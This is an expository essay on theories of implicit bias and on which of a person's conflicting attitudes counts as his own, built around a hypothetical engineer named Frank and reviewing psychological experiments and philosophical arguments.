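Wilson, Lindsey and Schooler proposed in 2000 that a new attitude can override an old one without replacing it. Frank may have grown up thinking of engineering as men's work and changed his mind at university. On this theory, he still has both attitudes. The old one comes to mind automatically, while the new one takes effort to retrieve. When he is in a hurry, he acts on the old one because he hasn't retrieved the new one.

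The MODE model and the dual-attitude theory therefore predict the same behavior from Frank under time pressure, but differ on what is in his memory. They also have different implications for attitude change. If Frank has two attitudes, an argument may immediately change what he says but leave his first reaction unchanged for years. Wilson and colleagues warn that psychologists who used only explicit measures may have exaggerated how easily people change their attitudes.

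In an experiment reported in *Of Two Minds* (2006), Robert Rydell and colleagues seemed to change people's implicit and explicit attitudes separately. Participants read about a person's behavior while the researchers flashed good or bad words too briefly for them to notice. The descriptions changed participants' explicit attitudes, and the flashed words changed their implicit ones. This pattern would be excellent evidence for dual attitudes if it were reliable, but Heycke and colleagues failed to reproduce it in a registered replication in 2018, so the experiment is weak evidence.

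An experiment by Gregg and colleagues, described in Johnson's *The Psychology of Bias* (2019), offers better support. Participants read a favorable story about one fictional tribe and an unfavorable story about another. An IAT then showed a preference for the first tribe. The experimenters then said a computer error had mixed up the tribes and asked participants to mentally swap the stories. On a second IAT, participants still preferred the first tribe, though much less than before.

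If their quick responses had simply followed their latest beliefs, the preference should have reversed. Instead, part of the old evaluation remained after the correction. But a single attitude that had changed only partway would produce the same score, so the experiment doesn't prove that people store two attitudes.

### Associations and judgments of truth

Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen's associative-propositional evaluation model places the division in how people process information, instead of in what they store. Johnson takes a similar case through the model step by step. For Frank it would go like this:

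1. Elena's name activates the idea of a woman, and the activation spreads to other ideas that Frank associates with women at work. Some are favorable, such as "capable", and others are not, such as "about to leave".
2. The unfavorable ideas outweigh the favorable ones, so Frank has a negative reaction and moves on to the next file.
3. When his colleague asks about her, the reaction turns into a thought that could be true or false: "This candidate isn't good enough."
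4. Frank compares the thought with his other beliefs, including that women make equally good engineers and that Elena's record is strong. They conflict, so he rejects the thought.

Frank's associations remain after he rejects the thought, so the reaction may return with the next woman's application. Under time pressure, he acts before he gets to the fourth step. Although reasons can change his judgments, his associations change mainly when he repeatedly encounters things together. Which associations come to mind also depends on context, so his reactions could vary from day to day while his stated view stays the same.

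If a statement's truth does not affect the associations people form, the word "not" should not affect them either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Gawronski and colleagues in which people formed equivalent implicit attitudes from a piece of information and from its negation. If Frank responded the same way, a poster saying that women are not worse engineers could strengthen the association it denies. He would not respond this way if he were judging whether the statement was true.

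Albarracín, Hart and McCulloch, in *Associating Versus Proposing or Associating What We Propose*, accept much of the model but reject its sharp distinction between the two processes. They argue that a proposition is itself an association in which order matters. For example, "Frank interviewed Elena" and "Elena interviewed Frank" link the same ideas in different orders. On their account, Frank's first reaction and his later judgment both consist of associations, but the judgment is more structured.

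The evidence about hurried or unmotivated people doesn't help to choose among these theories. Cameron and colleagues reviewed 167 studies that used priming tasks to predict behavior. According to Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, the correlation was about 0.40 where dual-process theories predict a strong relation, and about zero where they predict none. This supports the dual-process approach in general, but the theories all make this prediction.

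### Conflicting beliefs

On propositional accounts, the quick reaction is a belief too. The psychologist Jan De Houwer argues that associations leave out information that implicit attitudes seem to contain. "Women avoid engineering firms" and "engineering firms avoid women" use the same concepts, but believing one leads to different conclusions than believing the other. A mere link between women and engineering firms can't capture that difference. De Houwer also notes that people can form implicit attitudes from a single instruction or inference, as they form beliefs. On his view, Frank might believe both that women engineers are equally suited to the job and that they tend to leave early.

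Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, argues from how attitudes change that implicit biases come from unconscious beliefs. If he associates ten in the evening with beer, good advice won't stop him from thinking of beer at ten. To break the link, he would have to encounter one without the other many times, or come to pair them with a different feeling. So if an argument can change an implicit attitude directly, that attitude is not an association. De Houwer holds that people are conscious of the propositions behind their implicit biases, which fits better with participants' success in predicting their scores on the Implicit Association Test.

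Two experiments by Briñol and colleagues, which Johnson describes, are evidence that automatic responses are sensitive to reasons. In one, participants read either a strong argument for eating vegetables, about their health benefits, or a weak one, about their popularity at weddings. They took an IAT before and after reading, and only those who read the strong argument became more favorable to vegetables. Reading about vegetables in a favorable context was not enough, so the quality of the reasons seems to have mattered. The other experiment used arguments about race and had similar results. The tribe experiment is also evidence of sensitivity to reasons, since one instruction was enough to shrink the preference.

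In *What We Can (And Can't) Infer About Implicit Bias From Debiasing Experiments*, Byrd argues that Mandelbaum's conclusion is too strong. If scientists found that something besides calories affects body weight, it would not follow that calories have no effect. Similarly, if arguments can change implicit bias, it is not purely associative, but it could still be partly associative.

Arguments might even work through associations. Someone who reads a persuasive case for vegetables may think of many good things about them, and so repeatedly pair vegetables with something pleasant. But this reply can explain almost any result after the fact, a complaint Johnson makes about both sides. Supporters of associations can say that reasoning also affects associations, and supporters of beliefs can always add another hidden belief. Neither explanation helps much unless the theory predicts when it will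 apply.

If Frank's reaction is a belief, it should change soon after he accepts a good reason to give it up, without months of meeting women engineers. Under time pressure he would act on whichever belief comes to mind first, though predicting which one that is requires a further assumption. The surviving preference for the first tribe is a problem for the theory but doesn't refute it, because people sometimes keep ordinary beliefs after learning that the evidence was false. The failure to process negation is harder to explain, because a person who believes a statement should not have the same attitude as one who believes its opposite.

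The philosopher Neil Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" because they respond to a person's other thoughts in some cases but not others. This account fits the experiments well, but partly because it describes the unevenness without explaining it.

### A mixed pattern of dispositions

The theories so far treat an attitude as something in Frank's mind that causes his behavior. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead thinks that to believe women make equally good engineers is to be disposed to act and react as if it were true. Frank has many of these dispositions. He says it, argues for it and would vote for a policy based on it, but he hesitates over Elena's file. Schwitzgebel would say that Frank is in between believing and not believing it, and that there is no further fact about what he really thinks.

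*Understanding implicit bias* (2022) defends a view of this kind, on which an attitude is a feature of the whole person. On this view, we don't need to ask how many attitudes Frank has, because his quick reaction and his considered answer are both part of one untidy pattern.

An experiment by Cesario and colleagues shows why it can be useful to look at a person's pattern of responses and not just a single association. According to Brownstein and colleagues, some participants automatically associated Black people with danger. For them, the idea of a Black person brought fleeing to mind in an open field and fighting in an enclosed booth. Those who disliked confrontation tended to sit farther from a Black person, while confrontational participants sat closer, so the association alone could not predict where a participant would sit. Results that depend on this many conditions need replication,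 but the general point is plausible.

On the dispositional view, Frank's attitude changes with the balance of his dispositions. He comes closer to full belief in women's equality if good reasons affect his hesitations as well as his speeches. His behavior under time pressure is one part of the pattern and is not especially revealing of the rest. The view's main weakness is that it doesn't explain why time pressure brings out one disposition and a colleague's question brings out another. A psychologist would still need something like the MODE model to explain that.

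### Reactions that come from the situation

Frank's quick reaction may have more to do with where he is than with him. In 2017 Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed that scores on implicit tests mainly reflect the ideas a situation brings to mind, a view they called the "bias of crowds". Almost every engineer in Frank's office is a man. After a month in a firm run by women, he might not have hesitated over Elena. Galvan and Payne (2024) note in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* that people readily trace a chatbot's biased answers to the text it learned from, but tend to blame a person's character when that person has similar associations.

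Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, cite a study of students on 18 campuses who took an implicit test twice. Individual students' scores correlated at only 0.25 across the two occasions, but campus averages correlated at 0.72. When the researchers shuffled the students into random groups, the correlation between group averages fell to about the individual level, which shows that the campuses did differ.

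Stable averages don't show that the situation has a large effect on anyone, however. Suppose that differences between campuses account for only 1 percent of the variation in scores, and that a researcher tests 200 students on each campus this year and another 200 next year. The averages from the two years would correlate at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/200) = 0.67

Averaging removes most of the differences between individual students, so the small difference between campuses stands out.

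Connor and Evers argue in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020) that implicit bias is an attitude of individuals that tests measure with a lot of error. To illustrate this, they averaged scores from the Project Implicit website by day of the week. The averages were consistently highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, with a correlation of 0.95. Yet the day accounted for about 0.01 percent of the variation in individual scores, while a person's own previous score accounted for 6 percent.

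Payne and colleagues reply that they never meant that scores vary more between situations than between people, only that the variation between situations is more reliable. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about the data, and they agree that both people and situations affect scores. So "mainly reflect situations" is too strong a description of one person's score, though it may be a good description of what a large average measures.

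Some differences between places do seem to be lasting and important. In Payne's slides in the National Academies' *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, implicit bias today correlates with the share of the population that was enslaved in 1860, at 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Present-day inequalities in poverty and social mobility explain part of the link. But averages of self-reports can also show such patterns. In Connor and Evers's weekday data, average implicit and explicit bias correlated at 0.86.

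If Frank's surroundings cause his reaction, it should last as long as he stays in the same office and change when he moves. An argument might change it briefly, but it would soon return if he stayed in the office. This view makes no separate prediction about time pressure, though Frank has less chance to set aside what the office brings to mind when he is hurried.

An experiment by Gschwendner and colleagues, described by Brownstein and colleagues, tested whether context affects the stability of IAT scores. German participants took an IAT with German and Turkish faces twice, two weeks apart. Their scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.29 when the background was a picture of a garden and at 0.72 when it was a picture of a mosque. If the result holds up, context mattered. But the mosque was the same for everyone, so the stable differences in scores were differences between people. This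 suggests that Frank has a lasting tendency to react in a certain way in a certain setting, rather than a fixed trait or a reaction produced by his office alone.

### Do quick reactions conflict with explicit attitudes at all?

Every theory above assumes that Frank's reaction conflicts with what he openly thinks. Reis-Dennis and Yao argue in *'I Love Women'* that researchers have not shown such a conflict even in the people they study. A quick response can express an explicit attitude. For example, when a teenager lunges for a slice of pizza because he loves pizza, we don't need a hidden attitude to explain it.

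To show that quick responses come from something other than explicit prejudice, a researcher would have to rule out explicit prejudice. Researchers usually ask people how warmly they feel toward two groups, or which they prefer. But a man may believe that women are wonderful and belong on a pedestal, and also that they lack the aptitude for public office. He could sincerely report equal warmth toward women and men. If he then associated men with leadership on an IAT, a researcher would wrongly classify him as an egalitarian with an implicit bias.

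Longer questionnaires, which ask about specific beliefs, reduce the problem but don't remove it. Researchers usually add up the answers, and someone with a low total may still strongly agree with one prejudiced statement that explains his quick responses. Surprise at a test result doesn't settle the matter either, because people may be surprised that they couldn't keep an explicit attitude from affecting their sorting, or may have a mistaken idea of what equality requires.

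Brownstein and colleagues defend the distinction between implicit and explicit attitudes partly with a study by Bar-Anan and Vianello, who gave 24,015 people seven implicit and three explicit measures on race, politics and the self. A model with two constructs fitted the results better than a model with one. Adding indirect measures to self-reports also somewhat improves predictions of behavior. Reis-Dennis and Yao answer that predictive power is beside the point, because the indirect measures may be picking up explicit prejudices that the questionnaires missed. They are right, and the same objection applies to the two-construct model, since the second construct could be an explicit attitude that nobody asked about. *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism* likewise warns against drawing strong conclusions from a gap between two measures that don't correspond conceptually.

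A better reply is to look at cases in which a prior explicit prejudice is unlikely. Participants in the tribe experiment had no earlier views about the two fictional tribes, yet a preference survived after they learned that its basis was false. Fazio and Hilden showed people a commercial that pictured a Black man while describing a series of violent crimes. Viewers assumed he was the criminal, then learned he was the police officer who had made the arrest. Those who cared most about not being prejudiced reported feeling guilty. Their guilt suggests that they had violated a standard they accepted, which would be odd if they had endorsed the assumption.

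In Axt and colleagues' study, indirect measures still made a small contribution even though the self-reports included one of the more searching questionnaires that Reis-Dennis and Yao recommend. This also bears on the dispute, because if better questions accounted for that contribution too, there would be little left for a separate attitude to explain.

Some quick reactions probably do conflict with what people think, but a biased IAT score and a friendly answer about women are not enough to show that Frank's does. He might believe both that women are equally suited to careers and that men make better managers. Before calling his reaction disavowed, someone should ask him about the specific belief that would explain it.

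### What a model would miss or misread

The experiments count against the simplest theories on both sides. A single instruction or a good argument changed people's quick reactions, which should not have happened if those reactions were only associations built by repetition. But people also reacted alike to a statement and its negation, which is not what we would expect if the reactions were ordinary beliefs. Whether Frank has one attitude or two depends partly on whether two ways of using overlapping information count as two attitudes, and no reaction-time test can settle that.

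For a developer, the theories matter because they imply different mistakes. Suppose one model learns only from Frank's statements, and another only from the choices he makes in a hurry:

| Theory | What a model trained only on statements would miss | What a model trained only on quick choices would misread |
|---|---|---|
| MODE model | The evaluation that guides Frank when he has no time or reason to correct it | His uncorrected choices, as what he would choose with time to think |
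| Dual attitudes | The old attitude that his new one hasn't erased | The old attitude, as the only one he has |
| Associative-propositional model | Ideas that affect him before he judges whether they are true | Ideas he rejects, as things he believes |
| Propositional accounts | Beliefs that he acts on but doesn't state | One of several conflicting beliefs, as his whole opinion |
| Dispositional view | The hesitations that make him less than a full believer in equality | One part of a mixed pattern, as the whole of it |
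| Bias of crowds | The effect of the office on his reactions | The effect of the office, as a trait he would take to another job |
| Quick reactions as explicit attitudes | Prejudices that nobody asked him about | Possibly nothing, since his choices would express what he thinks |

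## Which of two conflicting attitudes is the person's own?

Frank doubted Elena when he opened her application and respected her work when he reread it. Someone forming an opinion of him may still want to know which response to base it on, regardless of how many attitudes he has in memory.

An action is attributable to a person when it expresses something about who he is. Brownstein (2015), in *Attributionism and Moral Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, gives the example of a passenger who steps on a stranger's toe in a crowded subway car. The passenger has been clumsy, but we learn nothing about his character. If he steps on the toe while shoving his way to his favorite spot by the window, a bystander may fairly think him a jerk, even if he never noticed the toe.

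An attitude is a person's own, in this sense, if it supports judgments of his character such as "kind" or "selfish". Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, contrast such attitudes with "psychic junk", the random thoughts and compulsive urges that can occur in someone without reflecting on his character. Philosophers disagree about whether Frank's doubt is psychic junk.

### What the person endorses

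In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug and also wants not to take it, but he wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. If the craving wins anyway, the addict can say that a force other than his own moved him.

Frankfurt wrote about desires, but the argument carries over to Frank's doubt:

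1. Frank tends to doubt women engineers, and he wants the doubt not to guide what he does.
2. In wanting this, he identifies with his respect for women's work and distances himself from the doubt.
3. An attitude is a person's own only if he identifies with it.
4. So the doubt is not Frank's own.

The best-known objection concerns the third premise. Frank's wish not to be guided by the doubt is itself a desire, so we also need to explain what makes that wish his own. He might have it only because of a company training course that he resents. If the wish needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire needs the backing of a fourth-order one, and so on without end. If it needs no backing, it is unclear why the doubt needed any. The philosopher Gary Watson raised this objection in 1975, arguing that higher-order desires are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing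 desires.

Frankfurt's first reply was that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every higher level at once. He later compared making this commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and is sure of the result can stop without being arbitrary, because they expect further checks to agree. Later still, he wrote that a person identifies with a desire if they are satisfied with it, which requires only that they have no restless wish to change their state of mind.

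Satisfaction stops the regress because it is not another desire. But people can also stop questioning themselves because they are depressed or tired, and that doesn't make their remaining desires more their own. Frankfurt's reply also makes ownership depend on how the rest of Frank's mind is arranged, which brings Frankfurt closer to his critics' views.

Watson's own solution was to look at what a person values instead of what he wants to want. A losing squash player may feel a strong urge to smash his opponent's face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. By this test Frank's doubt is not his own, because he sees no merit in it. Watson later conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly embrace a course of action that they don't judge best, which suggests that what a person stands behind can differ from what he values.

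Both versions have trouble with the way bias usually works in hiring. Levy's *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* describes studies in which people choose a man over a woman and cite his better qualifications. When the experimenters swap the candidates' names, people still choose the man, and now they cite the qualifications that had not been good enough for the woman. If Frank does this, he rejects the principle that men are better engineers but endorses each judgment that a particular man is better qualified. A defender of the endorsement view can answer that Frank would withdraw those judgments if he learned where they came from. That is plausible, but whether an attitude is Frank's own then depends on what he would endorse if he knew more, and nobody can find that out by asking him today.

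### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping slavery. Huck has learned that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft, and he believes it. He sets out in a canoe to report Jim, but when two armed men ask who is on the raft, he finds he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim and afterward scolds himself for being weak.

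The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used Huck in 1999 to argue against endorsement views:

1. Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in, and he regards his reluctance as a failing.
2. If only endorsed attitudes are a person's own, the reluctance is not Huck's own, and he deserves no credit for protecting Jim.
3. Huck does deserve credit.
4. So an attitude can be a person's own even though he rejects it.

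The third premise depends on why Huck balks at betraying Jim. If he had merely been squeamish about a confrontation, few people would praise him. Arpaly thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person during their weeks together, though he never puts this into words. On this reading, he balks because Jim is a person, which is a real reason not to betray him.

Arpaly and Schroeder proposed that an attitude counts toward praise or blame to the extent that it is integrated into the whole person. An integrated attitude is deep and does not conflict with other deep attitudes. This makes ownership a matter of degree. If Frank's doubt has influenced five years of shortlists, it is probably fairly deep, but it also conflicts with his sincere belief in equality. The doubt is then partly his, and he deserves less blame for it than a man who had the same doubt and was content with it. By the same reasoning,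 Huck deserves less credit than someone who protected Jim without any conflict, though some readers who admire Huck may find this hard to accept.

Angela Smith reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She holds that an attitude is a person's own if it reflects their judgment, conscious or not, about what counts as a reason. In a passage Brownstein quotes, Smith imagines a woman who has egalitarian views but finds herself treating someone's race as a reason not to trust or hire them. Smith thinks it makes perfect sense to demand that this woman justify her reaction, because her avowed beliefs don't settle what she regards as a reason.

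Levy and Brownstein both disagree with Smith. Levy thinks it makes no sense to ask someone to justify a racist reaction he has spent his life trying to get rid of, just as it makes no sense to ask him to justify the opposite of what he believes. Smith could reply that the man can answer by admitting that nothing justifies the reaction, whereas he couldn't give even that answer about a sneeze. The dispute depends partly on what the reaction is. If Frank treats Elena's name as evidence about her ability, Smith's demand for a justification is reasonable, but if the name merely triggers a bad feeling, Frank has no judgment to defend.

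### What the person cares about

Brownstein discusses a magazine essay by a stay-at-home father of twin girls. The father admires his wife, a doctor, and celebrates every advance women make, yet admits that in private he constantly objectifies women. Brownstein asks whether this objectifying reflects on the father himself or only on the culture around him.

His answer draws on work by Chandra Sripada, David Shoemaker and Agnieszka Jaworska, and it starts from what a person cares about. Caring about something, in their sense, is more than approving of it. A woman who cares about her old dog is glad when he recovers and worried when he limps, thinks of him when she plans a trip, and notices dogs like him in the street. People can be wrong about what they care about, and sometimes they are surprised to find out. The argument then goes as follows:

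1. An action reflects on a person if something she cares about causes it in the right way.
2. A person cares about something if it matters to her in a lasting way that connects her feelings, thoughts and conduct, whether or not she knows or approves of this.
3. In typical cases, biased behavior comes from a care of this kind.
4. So in typical cases, biased behavior reflects on the person.

The words "in the right way" exclude some indirect causes. Suppose Jack volunteers at a soup kitchen because he cares about people in need, and there he meets Jill. The next week he goes only to impress her. His concern for the poor helped cause the second visit, because without it he would never have met Jill, but the visit doesn't express that concern. To find out what motivates Jack, an observer could check whether he still volunteers when Jill is away, or whether he has started going to horror films,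 which she likes.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. Brownstein's first example is the simulated shooting task, in which most White participants mistakenly shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men. Fear seems to be involved, because participants who planned to think "safe" whenever they saw a Black face showed less bias, while those who planned to think "accurate" did not. His second example is résumé evaluation, where people who rate a woman's application lower also tend to offer her a lower salary and less mentoring. He concludes that the supposed danger of Black men, or the supposed superiority of men's intellect, matters to these participants in the relevant sense, even if they would deny it.

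That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A care is a pattern in one person, but Brownstein infers it from experiments with different people. He also assumes that IAT scores are stable and linked to shooting decisions, but the medical students' retests and Laukenmann and Calanchini's comparison of tasks cast doubt on both assumptions. Brownstein calls for studies that follow people over time and across several kinds of behavior. Until someone does them, his third premise is a reasonable hypothesis about some people.

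But the premise is easy to test in Frank's case. His colleagues could look at five years of his shortlists, whose feedback he trusts, whom he mentors, and how he reacts when a woman corrects him. The doubt would be hard to call junk if it turned up in all of these, but it would look much more like a reflex if it appeared only in the first seconds with a new file.

Jaworska would still object that the feelings involved are too primitive. She thinks an emotion can reveal what a person cares about only if it involves self-awareness and an understanding of one's situation, as grief and gratitude do. The fear of a driver who slams on the brakes doesn't qualify. Brownstein replies that many emotions fall between these extremes. A student who thinks tomorrow's chemistry test is minor may still dread it without noticing that she does, and her dread involves an understanding of exams and a wish to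 do well. This is a good reply about dread, but it is less clear that the faint unease Frank feels about a name involves a comparable understanding or wish.

The care-based view also allows that both attitudes are the person's own. Sripada calls the self a mosaic. It is irrational to believe two things one knows to be incompatible, but not to care about two such things, as many working parents do. So Frank may care about fairness to women and also, in the relevant sense, about men's supposed superiority.

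In the comments on a later post, Brownstein's *Implicitness and the Self*, the philosopher Shannon Spaulding asked how anyone could tell which care is more central, since which one prevails varies with the situation. Brownstein answered that we don't need to know which is the "truer" self to decide how to treat someone. Caring only makes moral evaluation appropriate in principle, and the right response also depends on our relationship to the person and on whether he knew, or ought to have known, about his bias. This is a sensible answer, but it means we shouldn't expect a theory of caring to identify Frank's one real self.

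### Are implicit attitudes too patchy to express anyone?

Levy's description of implicit attitudes as patchy leads him to the opposite conclusion from Brownstein's. In outline, he argues:

1. An attitude expresses a person only if it belongs to her evaluative stance, the body of commitments from which she judges and acts.
2. To belong to that stance, an attitude has to respond to the rest of what she thinks and combine with it in her reasoning.
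3. Implicit attitudes do this only in patches.
4. So behavior that owes its moral character to an implicit attitude does not express the person.

Levy points to odd experimental results to support the third premise. People will pay extra for clothing that a celebrity they admire has worn, but they will pay less extra if it has since been washed. Simple associations can't easily explain this, because people like clean laundry. They seem to infer unconsciously that something has washed off. Yet people also had trouble with negation and were uneasy about a container labeled "not poison".

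Holroyd, Scaife and Stafford (2017), in *Responsibility for implicit bias*, report that Levy also argues for excusing people on the grounds that they are not appropriately conscious of what they are doing and cannot exercise reflective control over it. The patchiness argument doesn't depend on either claim. It would apply even to someone who knew all about his bias, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that people can predict their scores.

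Brownstein disputes the first premise. He thinks Levy assumes that each person has a single, more or less unified stance, so that any attitude inconsistent with it can't be the person's own. If a person can be divided at the deepest level, the inconsistency doesn't show that the attitude isn't theirs.

The second premise is also questionable. A mother may go on loving her son whatever she learns about his crimes, and nobody concludes that the love isn't hers. Levy could answer that her love is stubborn but not patchy, since it influences nearly everything she thinks about her son. That seems right, so the argument excuses Frank only if his doubt has few connections with the rest of his thinking. Experiments on celebrity sweaters can't show how many it has.

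### Owning an attitude and answering for its effects

The philosopher Robin Zheng thinks these arguments often confuse the question of whether a biased act reflects badly on the person with that of who should deal with the damage.

Holroyd and colleagues explain Zheng's view with the example of Professor P, who campaigns against racism and believes that she treats her students equally. But she evaluates Black students' work slightly less glowingly than equally good work by other students, and she is a little less warm and patient with them. Because Professor P would not endorse this if she learned of it, Zheng sees good reason not to treat it as a fault in her. Professor P is still responsible for making up for what her students lost, just as a guest who accidentally breaks a glass should offer to replace it.

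Zheng calls this second kind of responsibility accountability. It depends on how a society distributes the burdens of harm, and it does not require a theory of the deep self. It also has a practical advantage, because usually nobody can tell whether bias affected a single evaluation. A department that found a gap across several hundred grades could correct them without deciding which professors to blame for which students' grades.

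The separation is not quite complete. Zheng says that someone harmed by implicit bias is owed an apology as well as compensation, but an apology normally admits fault. Holroyd and colleagues note that defenders of her view still have to describe a kind of apology that does not admit fault.

Zheng also worries that blame would make people defensive and perhaps more biased. She cites an experiment in which high-threat confrontation had that effect, but in later work by Scaife, Holroyd and colleagues, blaming people for implicit racial bias did not increase their bias. It strengthened their stated intentions to do something about it, and the change was still there six months later, perhaps because the participants already accepted the standard they had violated and wanted to know that they had violated it. Stating an intention is easy, though, and the study does not show that anyone behaved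 differently.

### A person whose reactions are kinder than his creed

Huck is the most famous example of someone who is better than his principles, but a closer match for Frank would be a colleague, Victor. Victor sincerely believes that women don't belong in engineering. But when he reads their applications, he finds himself interested in their work and keeps shortlisting them. He is annoyed with himself and means to stop.

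| View | Frank's doubt about women engineers | Victor's interest in women's work |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Not his own, because he rejects it | Not his own, because he rejects it |
| Whole self | Partly his own, if it runs deep | Partly his own, if it runs deep |
| Judgment | His own, if he treats a woman's name as a reason to doubt her | His own, if he treats her skill as a reason to interview her |
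| Care | His own, if it belongs to a lasting pattern of feeling and conduct | His own, if it belongs to a lasting pattern of feeling and conduct |
| Patchiness | Not his own, if it is cut off from the rest of his thinking | Not his own, if it is cut off from the rest of his thinking |
| Zheng | Not his own unless he would endorse it, but he should repair the harm | Not his own unless he would endorse it, and there is no harm to repair |

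Each test of ownership gives the same result for both men. Faraci and Shoemaker point out that theories of this kind normally assume that whether an attitude is good or bad makes no difference. Only Zheng's further question about repair distinguishes the men, because only Frank's reaction deprives anyone of an interview.

The views can still lead to different conclusions when the facts differ. Victor's interest in a candidate's bridge designs draws on all his engineering knowledge, so it may be much less patchy than Frank's unease about a name. Huck's sympathy for Jim is similar to Victor's interest. But anyone who excuses Frank just because he rejects his unease has to deny Victor credit for the same reason.

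### How people judge the two cases

Most people treat the cases differently. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave each of 54 students one of two stories about a man named Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn toward discrimination and acts on that feeling. In the other, loosely based on Huck, he believes in favoring his own race but sometimes feels drawn toward equality and acts on that feeling. In both stories, Jim wishes he could get rid of the feeling.

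The students rated whether Jim's "true self", the person he is deep down, was drawing him in the direction of the feeling. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), the average was 4.07 when the feeling favored equality and 5.63 when it favored discrimination. They were also more inclined to agree that Jim really valued equality (4.41) than that he really valued discrimination (6.63). Their ratings of his feelings and beliefs hardly differed between the stories.

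In a related reversal, people call a paid assassin weak-willed if he decides to quit and then kills for money anyway, but mostly don't if he decides to go on killing and then quits because it feels wrong. He acts against his decision in both cases.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, tested whether such judgments follow the values of the person judging. They described a man named Mark in two ways and asked liberals and conservatives which of his attitudes expressed his true self. Faraci and Shoemaker give the percentages for the two most relevant answers, and adding them together gives the share who counted Mark's feelings at all:

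| Judges | Mark's belief and feeling | Feelings only | Feelings and beliefs | Total counting his feelings |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liberals | Thinks homosexuality wrong, is attracted to men | 57% | 30% | 87% |
| Liberals | Thinks homosexuality acceptable, has negative feelings about same-sex couples | 38% | 43% | 81% |
| Conservatives | Thinks homosexuality wrong, is attracted to men | 26% | 42% | 68% |
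| Conservatives | Thinks homosexuality acceptable, has negative feelings about same-sex couples | 68% | 20% | 88% |

Judges who disagreed with Mark's beliefs were more likely to say that only his feelings were really his. The man in the second row is much like Frank, yet about 81 percent of liberals counted his negative feelings as part of who he is (last column). This complicates the usual summary that people exclude bad attitudes from the true self. Liberals' values mainly affected whether they also counted Mark's belief.

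### The replication

Two simpler studies from the same paper were repeated with 803 Americans by Lee and Feldman (2025) in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, after they had registered their plan. In the first, participants read about someone who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. They said whether the change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self" learned from society. The second study used changes toward liberal or conservative values to test whether liberals and conservatives would judge them differently.

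The effect sizes are partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors in the analysis are set aside. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study 1: moral direction of the change, forced choice | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Study 1: moral direction of the change, rating scale | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
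| Study 2: match between the judge's politics and the change | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The first effect shrank but was still large, and the second was about nine times as big as before. Liberals gave liberal changes an average rating of 6.11 and conservative ones 4.89, while conservatives gave conservative changes 6.63 and liberal ones 5.57. Part of the increase may come from the procedure. After each story, Lee and Feldman also asked whether the change was liberal or conservative, which could have led participants to think about politics when they judged the next one. The original sample of 201 was also small enough to give a poor estimate.

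People saw bad changes as less deep than good ones, but not as superficial. When participants had to choose, they traced an average of 2.72 out of four good changes to the true self, and 2.14 out of four bad ones. In a story about ethnic minorities, about 66 percent of participants attributed a change for the better to the person's true self, compared with 56 percent for a change for the worse.

Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people simply assume everyone is good deep down. In their experiments, a racist named Tom either spits on a Black man who has fallen or, against his own principles, helps him up. Some participants read that Tom had grown up on an isolated island where everyone taught him racism. Others read that he had learned to respect everyone and chose racism as an adult. The isolated upbringing lowered average blame for spitting from 6.68 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, but raised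 average praise for helping from 4.28 to 5.4.

The researchers repeated the study with 307 people and asked about Tom's true self. Participants tended to think the man who had chosen racism expressed himself more by spitting than by helping. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally believe others are good deep down. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest instead that people give others the benefit of the doubt when there is an obvious outside explanation for what they did. If so, observers will tend to excuse Frank as long as they can blame his upbringing, and Victor's creed will seem less truly his if he learned it from his father.

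### Judging one's own reactions

People may also judge themselves differently from how they judge others. In a 2024 study, *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups*, Mata and Vaz asked 216 people to rate their attitudes toward each of ten groups twice on a nine-point scale, first as fast as they could and then with as much time as they liked. Prejudice against five of the groups, including Black people and homeless people, is widely frowned upon, while dislike of the other five, such as terrorists, is socially acceptable.

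Participants then saw their fast and slow answers again and judged how well each one reflected a true attitude and predicted behavior. Half read that these were the most common answers of earlier participants, so the two groups judged the same kind of material and differed only in whose answers they thought they were judging.

People rated their own slow answers 0.17 points more authentic than their fast ones, on a scale where the typical spread between ratings is about 1. When they thought the answers came from others, the difference was 0.005, indistinguishable from zero. So Frank would probably say that his considered view of Elena is the real one, while his colleagues might see no reason to prefer it to his first reaction.

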